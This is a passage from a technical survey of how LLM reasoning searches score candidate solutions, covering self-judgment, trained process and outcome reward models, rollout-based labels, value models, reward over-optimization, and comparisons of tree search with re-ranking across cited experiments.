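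Log-probability was the best single score for stacking blocks but hurt results on word problems, probably because block moves come from a short list with fixed wording, which makes their probabilities comparable. A question about apples or money can be worded in many ways, and its probability depends partly on the wording.

### Replacing ratings with agreement

Small models can be too poor at judging steps for their ratings to be useful. Qi, Ma and colleagues (2024) found in *Mutual Reasoning Makes Smaller LLMs Stronger Problem-Solvers* that small models scored their own steps little better than at random. When they ran Reasoning via Planning for 32 rounds with LLaMA2-7B, only 24% of the solutions to GSM8K problems were correct.

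rStar never asks the model to rate an unfinished solution. The search completes each solution and scores it by how common its final answer is. It then adds that score to every node on the path, so it searches more from steps that often lead to common answers. As in ordinary voting, a correct answer still loses if it is uncommon.

For the final choice, rStar uses a second small model of similar ability. The program hides the end of a solution, starting at a random step, and has the second model complete it. One problem gives a + b = 8, b + c = −3 and a + c = −5 and asks for the product abc. The first model adds the equations to get a + b + c = 0, finds a = 3, b = 5 and c = −8, and answers −120. If the second model starts from the visible steps and also reaches −120, the program counts the solution as mutually consistent. If the second model makes a mistake and reaches −30, the first model's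 correct solution fails the test.

In this test, a second model solves part of a problem, which small models do better than judging whether an answer is right. But if the part it can see already contains the mistake, the second model may build on it and reach the same wrong answer.

On GSM8K, rStar raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 36.5% to 81.9% and LLaMA3-8B-Instruct's from 74.5% to 91.1%. These results compare a long search with a single chain of reasoning, so the gains reflect more sampling as well as better selection. The search also allowed five kinds of step, such as rephrasing the question or answering a smaller question again. In a test on 200 problems, using all five raised LLaMA3-8B's accuracy from 70.5% to 75.0% by improving the generator, not the evaluator.

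A year later, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SELT*, returned to ratings but treated each one as weak evidence. They changed the average score that guides Monte Carlo tree search so that a node with few ratings stays close to the average for the whole tree:

adjusted score = (2 × tree average + sum of the node's scores) / (2 + number of scores)

If the tree average is 0.5, one rating of 0.9 gives a node an adjusted score of 0.63, and eight ratings averaging 0.9 give it 0.82. A single lucky rating therefore can't draw the whole search to one node. The correction doesn't fix consistent errors, since eight mistaken ratings of 0.9 raise the score as much as eight accurate ones.

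SELT also groups similar answers and shows the model the best answer from each group when it rates a new one, so the model can compare the new answer with others. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 100 search steps per question, the full method scored 50% on university algebra, 80% on physics and 64% on chemistry, compared with 49%, 72% and 61% for a single chain of reasoning. Each subject had only about 100 questions, so the gains in algebra and chemistry could easily be chance.

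In algebra, across all the versions tested, the right answer was among the group representatives for 75–88% of questions, but the model picked it for only 46–63%. Some of the right answers among the representatives were probably lucky guesses, so this gap likely overstates the loss from poor judgment. The questions were multiple choice and SELT kept up to five representatives; five random guesses at a question with four options would include the right one 76% of the time. Wu and colleagues warn that mistakes in self-evaluation could spread through the tree.

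### How often a model accepts its own mistakes

The strongest evidence against self-judgment is the number of wrong answers that a model accepts. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 say "Yes" or "No" to whether its own answers were right, on samples from five sets of questions. The last column below gives the acceptance rate for right answers divided by the rate for wrong ones, which is the factor by which acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right.

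| Questions | Answers that were right | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school word problems | 93% | 99.2% | 84.4% | 1.18 |
| MATH, competition problems | 55% | 91.1% | 53.9% | 1.69 |
| TheoremQA, university problems | 44% | 94.5% | 76.8% | 1.23 |
| HotpotQA, facts from several passages | 67% | 99.4% | 97.1% | 1.02 |
| CSQA, common sense | 91% | 98.7% | 94.0% | 1.05 |

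GPT-4's verdicts on GSM8K were right 93.7% of the time overall, only slightly better than the 93.4% or so that would have come from accepting every answer. Even with the MATH rates, the best in the table, precision would be at most 30% on a problem that the generator solves one time in five.

Wang and colleagues suggest that when a problem is too hard for the model, its judgment of an answer may depend more on the answer's style than on whether the steps are correct. A wrong answer written in the model's usual confident style would then pass easily.

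These verdicts were single words with no reasoning before them. In a separate test on 160 answers from GPT-3.5, half of them wrong, reasoning before judging raised GPT-4's accuracy only from 78.8% to 79.4%, and GPT-3.5's from 50.6% to 54.4%. Later reasoning models write much longer checks, so this test is a poor guide to how much they gain from reasoning.

Poor verdicts also undermine self-correction. In Reflexion, a 2023 method, the model reviews a failed attempt, writes notes about what went wrong and tries again. Wang and colleagues found that Reflexion clearly beat majority voting when the program indicated whether each attempt was right. When GPT-4 had to judge that itself, Reflexion lost its advantage and did worse than a version that used agreement among samples. Qi and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Huang and others for a similar finding, that language models struggle to evaluate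 and correct their answers without outside feedback.

A model that can't tell when it is wrong may replace a right answer with a worse one, as happened with the database queries in Chen and colleagues' experiments. An exact checker prevents this by stopping the revisions once an answer passes. The interpretation of early successes with self-correction therefore depends on what stopped the revisions. If the program compared each attempt with the stored answer, the result shows that the model can use reliable feedback, but not whether it can provide that feedback itself.

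### Newer models

Newer models judge better than GPT-4 did in 2023, but they also generate better, and a stronger generator's mistakes tend to be harder to catch. To tell whether the gap between judging and generating has narrowed, an experiment would have to measure both abilities in the same model on the same problems.

The available figures suggest that judges relying on prompts alone have made limited progress. Venktesh, Rathee and Anand (2025), in *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling*, report that prompted models often judge reasoning less well than fine-tuned ones. In much of the newer work they describe, researchers train a model to check its own output instead of assuming it already can.

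The eight prompted judges in Iyengar's 2026 analysis accepted 51% of wrong answers to competition problems, close to GPT-4's 54% on similar problems. The comparison is loose because the judges, generators and prompts all differed. None of the eight was among today's strongest models, so the similar rates don't show that judging hasn't improved. Venktesh and colleagues stress that the gap between solving and checking depends on the task, since some problems are hard to solve but easy to check and others are the reverse. Self-judgment may work better for agents that look things up, because the model can judge a step by what it has just found.

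### Scoring progress instead of quality

A model that rates its own steps tends to be overconfident, giving high scores even to mediocre or invented ones. If every node gets 8 or 9 out of 10, the scores are little help in choosing between them. The search may also stop too early because a weak solution seems finished.

Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Reason Better*, propose asking how much the latest step improved matters, instead of how good the situation is. Their agent answers questions by searching Wikipedia, and the same model proposes the searches and judges the results. The judge sees the parent node's value and the full history, and returns a whole number from −4 to +4:

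value of child = value of parent + change

The program keeps the value between 1 and 10. The prompt tells the model to be harsh and to give −1 or less when a step brings no meaningful gain.

Suppose the question is where the director of a film was born. The root starts with a value of 1. The first search finds the director's name, so it earns +4 and raises the value to 5. The second search returns the same page, so it earns −1 and lowers the value to 4. A judge asked for an absolute rating might have given the second node 5 or even 6, because the director's name is still in the history, which now looks more thorough.

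The change also determines what the generator does next. If the value rises, the generator continues along the same branch. Otherwise, it tries a different kind of search. Once the value reaches 8, it writes an answer.

Li and colleagues tested the parts of the system with GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, on four sets of questions, where each question requires several facts. All versions had the same limits on searches and generated text. The figures are the average share of answers that exactly matched the stored answers.

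| Method | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Separate attempts with a majority vote | 26.8% |
| Tree search, next node chosen at random | 21.5% |
| Tree search guided by the model's scores | 30.9% |
| The same, favouring high scores more as the budget runs out | 38.8% |

Without an evaluator, the tree search was worse than voting. The model's own scores added 9.4 points, even though writing the judgments used part of the budget. A prompted reasoning model can therefore usefully judge its own steps, at least when each step returns text that it can compare with the question.

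The experiment doesn't show that scoring progress was the reason, because Li and colleagues did not run the same search with absolute ratings, and the instruction to be harsh might have reduced overconfidence by itself. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, the search will reach an answer with high probability if the budget is large enough. The proof doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct, because the search uses the model's own score to determine when it has enough evidence.

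Adding up changes also lets small errors accumulate. If the model overrates each step by half a point on average, a node six steps deep scores three points too high. A node that deserves 5 then reaches 8, and the generator answers too soon.

### Repeating the judgment

Iyengar shows when taking the majority of several judgments reduces errors. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct generated candidate answers to MATH-500 competition problems and GPQA science questions. Each judgment came from one of eight prompted judges, drawn at random, and the majority decided whether to accept the answer.

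A majority vote over several calls is less likely than a single call to accept a wrong answer that fools only a few of the judges, but more likely to accept one that fools most of them. If six of the eight judges would accept a certain wrong answer, one random call accepts it 75% of the time and a majority of nine calls accepts it 95% of the time. If only two would accept it, the majority vote lowers the acceptance rate from 25% to 5%.

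Correct answers also benefit from the majority, so the outcome depends on which rate grows by the larger factor. Nine calls lower the precision ceiling compared with one call if

(wrong answers accepted with nine) / (wrong answers accepted with one) > (right answers accepted with nine) / (right answers accepted with one)

On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six judges. Increasing the number of calls from one to nine raised the acceptance rate from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong answers (a factor of 1.05) and from 93.1% to 95.5% for right answers (a factor of 1.03). The ceiling fell on 61% of the problems but rose on enough of the others that the average hardly changed. The share of problems solved changed by between −0.3 and +0.1 points, so the eight extra calls brought almost no benefit.

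On GPQA, the judges' mistakes overlapped less. Using nine calls cut acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised acceptance of right answers by 7%. Accuracy rose by 1.2 percentage points with four candidates, 3.3 with 16 and 4.8 with 64. The benefit grew with the number of candidates because a larger pool contains more wrong answers that the judges could accept.

These judges were separate models, whereas self-judgment asks one model repeatedly, so the replies differ only through random sampling or changes to the prompt. If the model always gives the same verdict on the same answer, nine calls give no more information than one. When judging its own answer, a model is also likely to repeat the misunderstanding that led it to write the wrong answer. Repeated self-judgment will therefore probably gain less than the eight judges did on GPQA, and it could do as badly as they did on MATH-500,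 or worse.

Repetition can still help a search when individual ratings are noisy, as it did in Koh and colleagues' web experiments, where GPT-4o both chose the actions and judged the pages. Averaging 20 coarse ratings can separate two pages that a single rating would leave tied. Averaging can't correct an error that the model makes every time, such as treating "agend" as a misspelling. Rating a sample of nodes several times will show how much the ratings vary. If they hardly ever change, more calls to the same model with the same prompt will raise the cost but add little information.

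## Training a reward or value model

A trained evaluator can correct mistakes that repeated self-judgment leaves in place, because it can learn from solutions with known results. Most of the work is collecting solutions, labeling them and training the network before the search begins. The labels largely determine what the evaluator's scores mean.

### Learning from final answers

The cheapest labels come from problems with known answers. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, introduced the GSM8K word problems along with a recipe that later outcome reward models have followed closely:

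1. Fine-tune a generator on the training problems, stopping early so that its solutions stay varied.
2. Sample 100 solutions to each problem. Label a solution 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Train a second network to predict the label from the problem and the solution.

If the network gives a solution a probability r of being correct, and the label is y, the loss is the cross-entropy

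loss = −[ y × ln r + (1 − y) × ln(1 − r) ]

A score of 0.9 costs 0.11 for a correct solution and 2.30 for a wrong one, so confident mistakes count most heavily in training.

Cobbe and colleagues trained their network to make a prediction after every token, using the same label for every token in a solution. It learned more slowly than a version that made a single prediction at the end, but eventually performed better. Its early predictions are estimates of value, for the reason Yu and colleagues later gave. Re-ranking 100 solutions with the trained network improved results about as much as making the generator 30 times larger. Re-ranking didn't help when the training set was small, probably because the network memorised right answers instead of learning to recognise good reasoning.

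A single label for a whole solution doesn't mark where the errors are, so the network has to infer that. If a solution has nine correct lines and one wrong one, all ten get a 0, and a solution in which two errors cancel out gets a 1.

### Human labels for each step

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had people label the steps instead. Their dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions that a version of GPT-4 wrote to competition problems. A step is positive if it is correct and makes progress, neutral if it is correct and reasonable but makes no progress, and negative otherwise. In the game of 24, 8 + 8 = 16 might well count as neutral. The labellers knew the final answer but had no worked solution, and for most of the data they stopped at the first negative step.

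With two labels, the loss for a process reward model adds up the cross-entropy over the labelled steps:

loss = −Σ [ y(i) × ln r(i) + (1 − y(i)) × ln(1 − r(i)) ]

where y(i) is the label for step i and r(i) is the predicted probability that the step is correct. With three labels, the model learns in the same way to give the right label a high probability.

A reward model learns little from obvious mistakes, so the researchers mostly gave human labellers wrong solutions that the current reward model scored highly. They estimated the benefit in a smaller experiment, where a large reward model provided the labels instead of people. Labels on solutions chosen this way were about 2.6 times as useful as labels on random solutions.

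The process reward model chose a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 held-out problems, from as many as 1,860 candidates per problem. It beat an outcome reward model and majority voting at every number of samples, and its lead grew as samples were added. The two reward models were trained on different solutions, but step labels also gave clearly better results than outcome labels in a smaller experiment that used the same solutions for both.

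Re-ranking needs one number per solution, so the program has to combine the step scores. Lightman and colleagues multiplied them, which penalises long solutions. Ten steps at 0.95 give a product of 0.60, while five steps at 0.92 give 0.66, even though every step in the longer solution scores higher. Taking the lowest step score would reverse the order. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective* (2024), Snell, Lee and colleagues got their best results from the last step's score alone. A tree search can use the newest step's score to rank partial solutions, but errors in the early scores then affect which solutions get finished.

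### Labels from rollouts

Labelling steps by hand is slow and expensive. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li, Shao and colleagues, 2023) replaced human labels with labels computed from rollouts. A language model finishes the solution eight times from a given step, and a program compares each result with the known answer. If three of the eight completions succeed, the step's soft label is 3/8. The hard label is 1 if any completion succeeds and 0 if none does, so the same step would get a 1.

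Shao and colleagues found that hard and soft labels gave about the same results, and trained on hard labels because those fit the usual training software. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) uses soft labels directly in the cross-entropy loss. If the soft label is 0.375, the loss is lowest when the model's score is also 0.375, so the model learns to predict a probability rather than a yes-or-no label.

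Eight completions give only a rough estimate of a step's success rate. If the true rate is 0.375, the standard error is √(0.375 × 0.625 / 8), or about 0.17, so two equally promising steps could easily receive labels of 2/8 and 4/8.

The method also takes a lot of computation, since a ten-step solution needs 80 completions. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes a shortcut from an earlier system, OmegaPRM, which looks for the first error by binary search. OmegaPRM tests the middle step first, then searches the later steps if a completion from there succeeds and the earlier steps if none does. This takes three or four tests instead of ten, provided that the completer can succeed before the error and can't succeed after it.

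Even rough labels proved useful. When Shao and colleagues re-ranked 256 solutions from DeepSeek-67B, their process reward model reached 93.3% on GSM8K and 47.0% on the harder MATH500. An outcome reward model reached 92.6% and 45.3%, and majority voting reached 88.2% and 45.4%. Either trained model provided most of the gain on GSM8K, but only the process reward model beat majority voting on MATH500.

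### What a rollout label measures

A rollout label estimates how often a particular completer reaches the right answer from a step, not whether the step is valid. The step 8 + 8 = 16 is valid but gets a label of 0. A sound first step in a hard proof may also get 0 if the completer can't finish the proof.

The opposite error happens when a completer recovers from a wrong step. Suppose a solution contains the line 12 × 15 = 170, and several completions recalculate the product as 180 and finish correctly. The wrong line then gets a good label. It can also get one when a second mistake happens to cancel the first.

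Hard labels make lucky recoveries more damaging. If the completer reaches the right answer 5% of the time after an invalid step, the chance that at least one of N completions succeeds is 1 − 0.95^N, which is 19% with four completions, 34% with eight and 81% with 32. Shao and colleagues compared hard and soft labels with their own judgments of 160 GSM8K steps. Hard labels were 86% accurate with four completions. With more completions, hard labels became less accurate, while soft labels moved closer to the human judgments.

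Reasoning models recover from mistakes so often that the labels can stop distinguishing between steps. *Athena* (2025) used a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 as the completer and reports that more than 98% of steps were labeled correct. Those labels may be accurate estimates of that model's chances of reaching the right answer, but they don't identify which steps are wrong.

Whether this is a problem depends on how the search uses the evaluator. Rollouts completed by the search's own generator measure that generator's chance of success, which is what the search needs when choosing which node to extend. But accepting a solution whose reasoning must be sound requires checking that the steps are valid.

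*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), from the team behind the Qwen models, reports that rollout labels gave worse results than labels from people or from a language-model judge, which the team attributes to the rollout labels' dependence on the generator. The team then kept only the solutions where rollouts and the judge agreed on the location of the first error, about 40% of 860,000. On ProcessBench, a test of finding the first error, training on this smaller set clearly beat training on all the rollout labels and matched training on all the judge's labels. For re-ranking, however, the three sets of labels gave nearly the same results, so a model that is better at finding errors may be no better at choosing answers.

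### Labels from a judge or a proof checker

A language model can label steps without rollouts, but its labels may be unreliable on reasoning. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains a process reward model for questions that require document searches, using labels written by the reasoning model QwQ-32B. The research team labelled 50 attempts by hand and agreed with QwQ-32B on 84% of the steps.

A second audit compared the labels with those of a frontier model, using kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Kappa was 0.82 for answers, 0.52 for searches and only 0.12 for reasoning steps. Reasoning steps were hard to label partly because the judge had to decide whether each one added useful new information.

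*LeanPRM* (2026) labels each step by translating it into Lean and checking whether Lean accepts it. The translation can introduce errors. In one example, a sound step used the fact that x − y divides x^m − y^m, but it was labelled wrong because the translation named the library theorem in a form that Lean didn't accept. As with the unproved steps in ProofGap, a failed check was not evidence that the claim was false.

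Labels can also disagree because they follow different rules. LeanPRM marks the first step that lacks a justification, whereas ProcessBench does not count a missing justification as an error if the solution is still valid. LeanPRM's evaluator will therefore look too strict on ProcessBench, even when it applies LeanPRM's rule perfectly.

### Value models and temporal-difference targets

The simplest target for a value model is the final result, copied to every earlier point in the solution. Training can use cross-entropy, as before, or the squared error

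loss = (target − v)²

where v is the predicted value. If many solutions passed through the same point, either loss would be lowest when v equalled their success rate. In practice, most partial solutions appear only once in the training data, so each target is a 0 or a 1 that depends partly on luck.

Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Get Lost in the Trees*, reduced this noise with temporal-difference targets, an older idea from reinforcement learning. The target mixes the final result G with the value model's own scores for the later steps. For a node followed by m unfinished nodes with scores v(1) to v(m),

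target = (1 − λ) × [ v(1) + λ × v(2) + … + λ^(m−1) × v(m) ] + λ^m × G

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1. With λ at 0.8 and two later scores of 0.6 and 0.9, the target is 0.2 × (0.6 + 0.72) + 0.64 = 0.90 if the solution succeeds and 0.26 if it fails. One lucky or unlucky ending therefore shifts the target by 0.64 instead of 1. But errors in the later scores also become part of the target. Setting λ to 1 leaves only the final result.

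### Evaluators that reason before scoring

The models described so far return numbers, usually in a single pass, while a generative reward model writes its assessment as text. *ScalePRM* (2025) compares three formats for this assessment: a single yes or no for the final answer, a verdict on each step, and an explanation before each verdict. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes the training loss for the third format as combining the ordinary language-model loss on the explanation with a loss on the step's score.

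*GenPRM* (2025) adds code to the written check, so that a program can confirm a calculation instead of the model judging it. The evaluator outperformed earlier process reward models on ProcessBench and several mathematics datasets, and improved further with more computation. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) presents ThinkPRM, which is built on models that already write long chains of reasoning. It can be forced to check a doubtful solution for longer, using more computation. Reasoning models prompted without further training were of limited use as evaluators during search.

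These checks can take more tokens than the solution itself. Suppose a solution has ten steps and 500 tokens. An ordinary process reward model scores every step in one pass over the text. A generative model that writes 100 tokens about each step produces 1,000 tokens, twice the length of the solution. Four independent checks with a vote would take 4,000 tokens, enough to generate eight more solutions. A fair test would let the simpler evaluator choose from those extra solutions too. In a tree search, the program would also have to check many nodes that never become finished solutions.

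### Measuring over-optimization

Cobbe and colleagues found in 2021 that searching over more solutions could lower accuracy. With their 6-billion-parameter models, accuracy rose until the evaluator had 400 solutions to choose from, then fell. They suspected that the larger samples contained more wrong solutions that the evaluator could wrongly score highly.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurement of overoptimization. Human judges would have had to rate an enormous number of answers, so the researchers instead treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the large model's preferences between pairs of answers. They then used a small model to select the best of N answers and scored the selected answer with the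 large one. The prompts were general instructions, not mathematics problems.

As N grew, the true score rose and then fell. The gain over an unselected answer followed the formula

gain = d × (α − β × d), where d = √( ln N − (N − 1) / N )

The quantity d measures how far selection has moved the answers away from the generator's usual output. The constant α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how fast over-optimization cancels the gain. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula to values of N up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

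The gain is largest at d = α / (2β). If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the peak would be at d = 2, or about 150 answers. The gain would be 0.83 with 10 answers, 1.00 with 150, 0.95 with 1,000 and 0.66 with 60,000. With values like these, re-ranking somewhat too many answers reduces the gain only slightly, because d grows very slowly with the number of answers.

Larger reward models and more training data gave better true scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models barely beat chance. Beyond that, adding data improves them slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) finds that the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons fits the results well from 600 to 300,000 comparisons.

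Simple random noise alone can't explain why quality falls. Suppose that quality and noise are independent and both follow a bell curve with the same spread. An answer that scores one point above average is then, on average, half a point better than average. The score exaggerates the improvement, but choosing a higher-scoring answer still tends to give a better one. Gao and colleagues concluded that there must be other errors, or noise that doesn't fit these assumptions. For example, some feature of a bad answer might raise its score.

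Such errors have more chances to occur in tree search, because it selects at every level instead of once at the end. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) treats re-ranking as a one-level beam search and studies the bias that comes from repeatedly taking the highest of several noisy scores. As with the 100 equally accurate scripts, the highest score is too high on average even when all the nodes are equally good.

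### Beam search against a process reward model

Snell and colleagues saw the effect in mathematics. They trained a process reward model on rollouts from Google's PaLM 2 and searched for solutions to 500 competition problems, with budgets of up to 256 solutions per problem. Beam search did much better than re-ranking with small budgets but often did worse with large ones.

Some of the solutions the search found ended in repetitive steps that added almost nothing, and others were only one or two steps long. Looking a few steps ahead before scoring each node should have given more accurate scores, but it generally did worst for the same budget, partly because looking ahead used so much of that budget.

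Snell and colleagues divided the problems into five groups by how often the generator could solve them without help. On the two easiest groups, beam search got worse as its budget grew. On the next two, it consistently beat re-ranking, and on the hardest group no method made much progress. They argue that the evaluator is mostly right about easy problems, so more search mainly amplifies its remaining errors. On harder problems, the generator rarely writes a correct solution unaided, and even imperfect guidance helps it find one.

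### Tree search on 23 test sets

In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) tested whether a process reward model (PRM) made tree search worth the extra computation. They used one generator, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, and its companion 7-billion-parameter reward model on 23 test sets, ranging from school arithmetic to olympiad mathematics. The accuracies below are averages over the test sets.

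| Method | Accuracy | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of 8 | 71.4% | 82 million |
| Re-ranking of 8, by last step's score | 72.7% | 82 million |
| Beam search, by cumulative score | 71.9% | 210 million |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% | 894 million |
| Greedy best-first search | 46.0% | 652 million |
| Perfect choice among 8 | 79.8% | 82 million |

No tree search did significantly better than re-ranking. Beam search and Monte Carlo tree search were not significantly worse, but they generated about 2.5 and 11 times as many tokens, respectively. Greedy best-first search, which always extends the highest-scoring node in the tree, reached a finished answer only about half the time.

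Cinquin and colleagues also designed a search that keeps sampling next steps until the expected improvement in the score no longer justifies another sample. It averaged 71.4% at best, significantly below re-ranking. Finding steps with higher scores didn't help because the scores predicted success poorly. The correlation between the score and the correctness of the answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. Monte Carlo tree search may have been less affected because it completed each solution with a rollout and used only the final score.

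The experiment is limited because the Qwen team filtered labels to help the reward model locate invalid steps. The model's scores may therefore reflect whether a step is valid more than how likely the generator is to reach a correct answer from it. That would make the reward model a weak value model even if it were good at finding invalid steps.

One test set also strongly affected the averages. On science and mathematics questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, Monte Carlo tree search scored 31.7% and re-ranking scored 74.0%. Without that set, tree search would have averaged 73.0% and re-ranking 72.6%. On two years of the AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest, tree search solved 15 of 60 problems and re-ranking solved nine. Sixty problems are too few to be conclusive, but the difference fits Snell and colleagues' finding that search helps most when problems are hard but the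 model can still solve them.

### Removing duplicates and noise

Wang and colleagues looked for ways to fix tree search. They found that it wasted computation on duplicates, treating "3 + 4 = 7" and "4 + 3 = 7" as separate nodes. They also found that correct solutions to the same problem could get very different scores, especially on hard problems. A search guided by such scores keeps jumping between branches and may finish few of them.

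Their system, FETCH, addresses both problems. A small network turns each new step into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the program merges steps with similar lists, keeping the highest of their scores. An off-the-shelf network often failed to detect differences between numbers in the text, so the researchers trained it on pairs of steps, labelled by whether the generator would continue from both in the same way. To reduce noise, they used temporal-difference targets and averaged two evaluators' scores.

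| Method | GSM8K | Tokens per problem | MATH500 | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-ranking of 10 | 81.9% | 830 | 35.2% | 2,440 |
| Vote of 10, weighted by score | 81.7% | 830 | 37.2% | 2,440 |
| Best-first search | 82.4% | 2,470 | 38.2% | 6,510 |
| Best-first search with FETCH | 85.2% | 870 | 38.4% | 3,040 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 83.8% | 10,700 | 37.4% | 59,000 |
| Monte Carlo tree search with FETCH | 85.3% | 2,600 | 40.0% | 22,900 |

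On GSM8K, the repaired best-first search beat re-ranking by 3.3 points with nearly the same number of tokens. The evidence for search is weaker on MATH500, where FETCH averaged two evaluators' scores but did not use temporal-difference targets. The best result beat the weighted vote by 2.8 points, or 14 problems out of 500, but used over nine times as many tokens. These token counts also exclude the compute needed to run a second evaluator.

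Merging alone brought best-first search to 83.6% accuracy on GSM8K. Adding temporal-difference targets raised this to 84.3%, averaging two evaluators instead raised it to 84.8%, and doing both raised it to 85.2%. Averaging helped more than the targets, but the targets add no computation during search.

Best-first search worked in Wang and colleagues' experiment even without the repairs, but it solved only 46.3% of GSM8K in Cinquin and colleagues' experiment. Cinquin and colleagues used a much stronger generator, which reached 96.4% on the same problems with re-ranking. A likely reason for the difference is that Wang and colleagues trained a value model on their own generator's solutions. If a reward model's scores tend to fall as a solution gets longer, best-first search keeps returning to short, unfinished solutions. A good value model's scores should not fall this way along a promising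 path.

### Results from 2026

Trained evaluators have continued to improve. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) trains a reward model on both step labels and final-answer labels. The model had the highest average accuracy on MATH500 when re-ranking between 8 and 128 solutions from each of six generators. It slightly outperformed the Qwen reward model, which was trained on many more step labels.

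In *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter generator combined with a process reward model roughly matched a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family on three mathematics datasets. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a theoretical argument that beam search has an advantage over re-ranking even when the evaluator is imperfect.

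*KARL* (2026) applies a value model to agents that look up information. Trained on the agent's own attempts, the model predicts after every token whether the attempt will succeed. At each step, the search generates several continuations and keeps the one with the highest value. It repeats the whole search several times, then picks the best answer or takes a weighted vote. A value model with 4 billion parameters was enough to improve the agent's results.

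These results favour training an evaluator, but they don't overturn the findings on tree search. The six-generator comparison tested reward models used for re-ranking, and the 3-billion-parameter result compares a small model that searches with a large one that doesn't. Neither shows that tree search beats re-ranking when both use the same evaluator and amount of computation.

### New subjects and new generators

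Lightman and colleagues tested their reward models on 234 questions from recent exams in calculus, chemistry, physics and contest mathematics. Choosing among 100 solutions to each question, the process reward model got 72.9% right, the outcome reward model 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%. The outcome model beat voting only on the contest problems. In calculus it scored 68.9%, compared with 80.0% for voting, and it also trailed in chemistry and physics.

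That test used new subjects, but the same generator that had written the training solutions. In Cinquin and colleagues' experiment, the reward model's scores tracked correctness better on GSM8K and MATH, which its training had covered, than on the other test sets.

Changing the generator can do more damage to an evaluator's performance. Snell and colleagues first trained a reward model for PaLM 2 on PRM800K, whose solutions came from GPT-4. Even simple re-ranking easily exploited the model's errors, so they made new labels from PaLM 2's own rollouts. Shao and colleagues also got better results from their own labels than from PRM800K with LLaMA-based generators, although their dataset was also four times larger. Feng and colleagues' value model lost most of its lead in the game of 24 when GPT-3.5 replaced the generator it had learned from.

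Training the same generator further can have a similar effect. Before reinforcement learning, Shao and colleagues' reward model chose correct answers from Mistral-7B on 37.3% of MATH500 problems, compared with 35.1% for voting. Afterwards, the generator had improved, but the old reward model reached only 41.1%, slightly below voting at 42.3%. Upgrading a generator will therefore likely require collecting new solutions and retraining the evaluator.

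The evaluator's size matters too. In Shao and colleagues' tests on GSM8K, a 70-billion-parameter reward model became more accurate as the number of candidates grew, while a 7-billion-parameter one became less accurate. When the small reward model judged a large generator's solutions, it did worse than voting. Cobbe and colleagues had found that a large generator with a small evaluator beat a small generator with a large evaluator. These findings are compatible because a strong generator may score well even when its evaluator adds nothing.

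### Rare solutions to hard problems

The hardest problems are a difficult case for a trained evaluator, since its training data contains few correct solutions to them. Hong, Yu and Pan (2026), in *Amortized Reasoning Tree Search*, compared three losses using the same small network and the same training solutions. One was the squared error. Another, the pairwise loss, compares a better solution with a worse one:

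loss = −ln σ( score of better − score of worse )

where σ turns the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. The third, flow matching, trains the score of each node to equal the sum of the scores of the nodes that follow it. A correct finished solution counts as 10 and a wrong one as 0.1, so a single success can outweigh many failures.

Despite the paper's title, its main experiments used re-ranking. With 16 solutions per problem from Qwen2.5-7B, flow matching reached 74.6% on MATH500, squared error 73.8% and the pairwise loss 67.4%. Flow matching's lead over squared error is four problems.

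The difference was larger on a subset of problems that a version of the generator trained with reinforcement learning had failed to solve in 16 attempts. Picking at random from the original generator's solutions gave a correct solution 2.7% of the time. The two ordinary evaluators did worse than that, at 1.7%, while flow matching reached 6.9%. Hong and colleagues suggest that training with the ordinary losses makes an evaluator score correct reasoning lower when it is rare. The success rates are so low that a few problems could change the comparison.

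How much any of these evaluators added on the full test is also unclear. Hong and colleagues report 73.9% for the generator with 16 samples and no trained evaluator, but they describe this figure both as random sampling and as an upper limit. Choosing a sample at random should give about 57.7%, the generator's accuracy with one attempt, and choosing perfectly would give 88.6%. If the 73.9% came from a majority vote, the best trained evaluator improved on voting by less than a percentage point.

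## When search can do without a separate reward model

Tree search needs an order in which to extend its nodes and a rule for stopping. A separate reward model can supply both and is common in tree search, but it is not required. For example, a proof search can extend the partial proof to which its generator gave the highest probability, and stop when Lean accepts a finished proof. In practice, the usefulness of a reward model depends on how much it improves on the order the search would otherwise use.

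### Why many systems train one

The main reason is that exact checks reveal little about unfinished work, whereas a value model gives a score for any partial solution.

Rollouts can also score partial solutions, but they take more compute and often give no useful information. Suppose the generator can finish a proof from a certain node 1% of the time. There is about a 90% chance that ten rollouts from that node will all fail, giving it a score of zero, the same as a dead end. A good value model could distinguish the node from a dead end in one forward pass, without generating any text.

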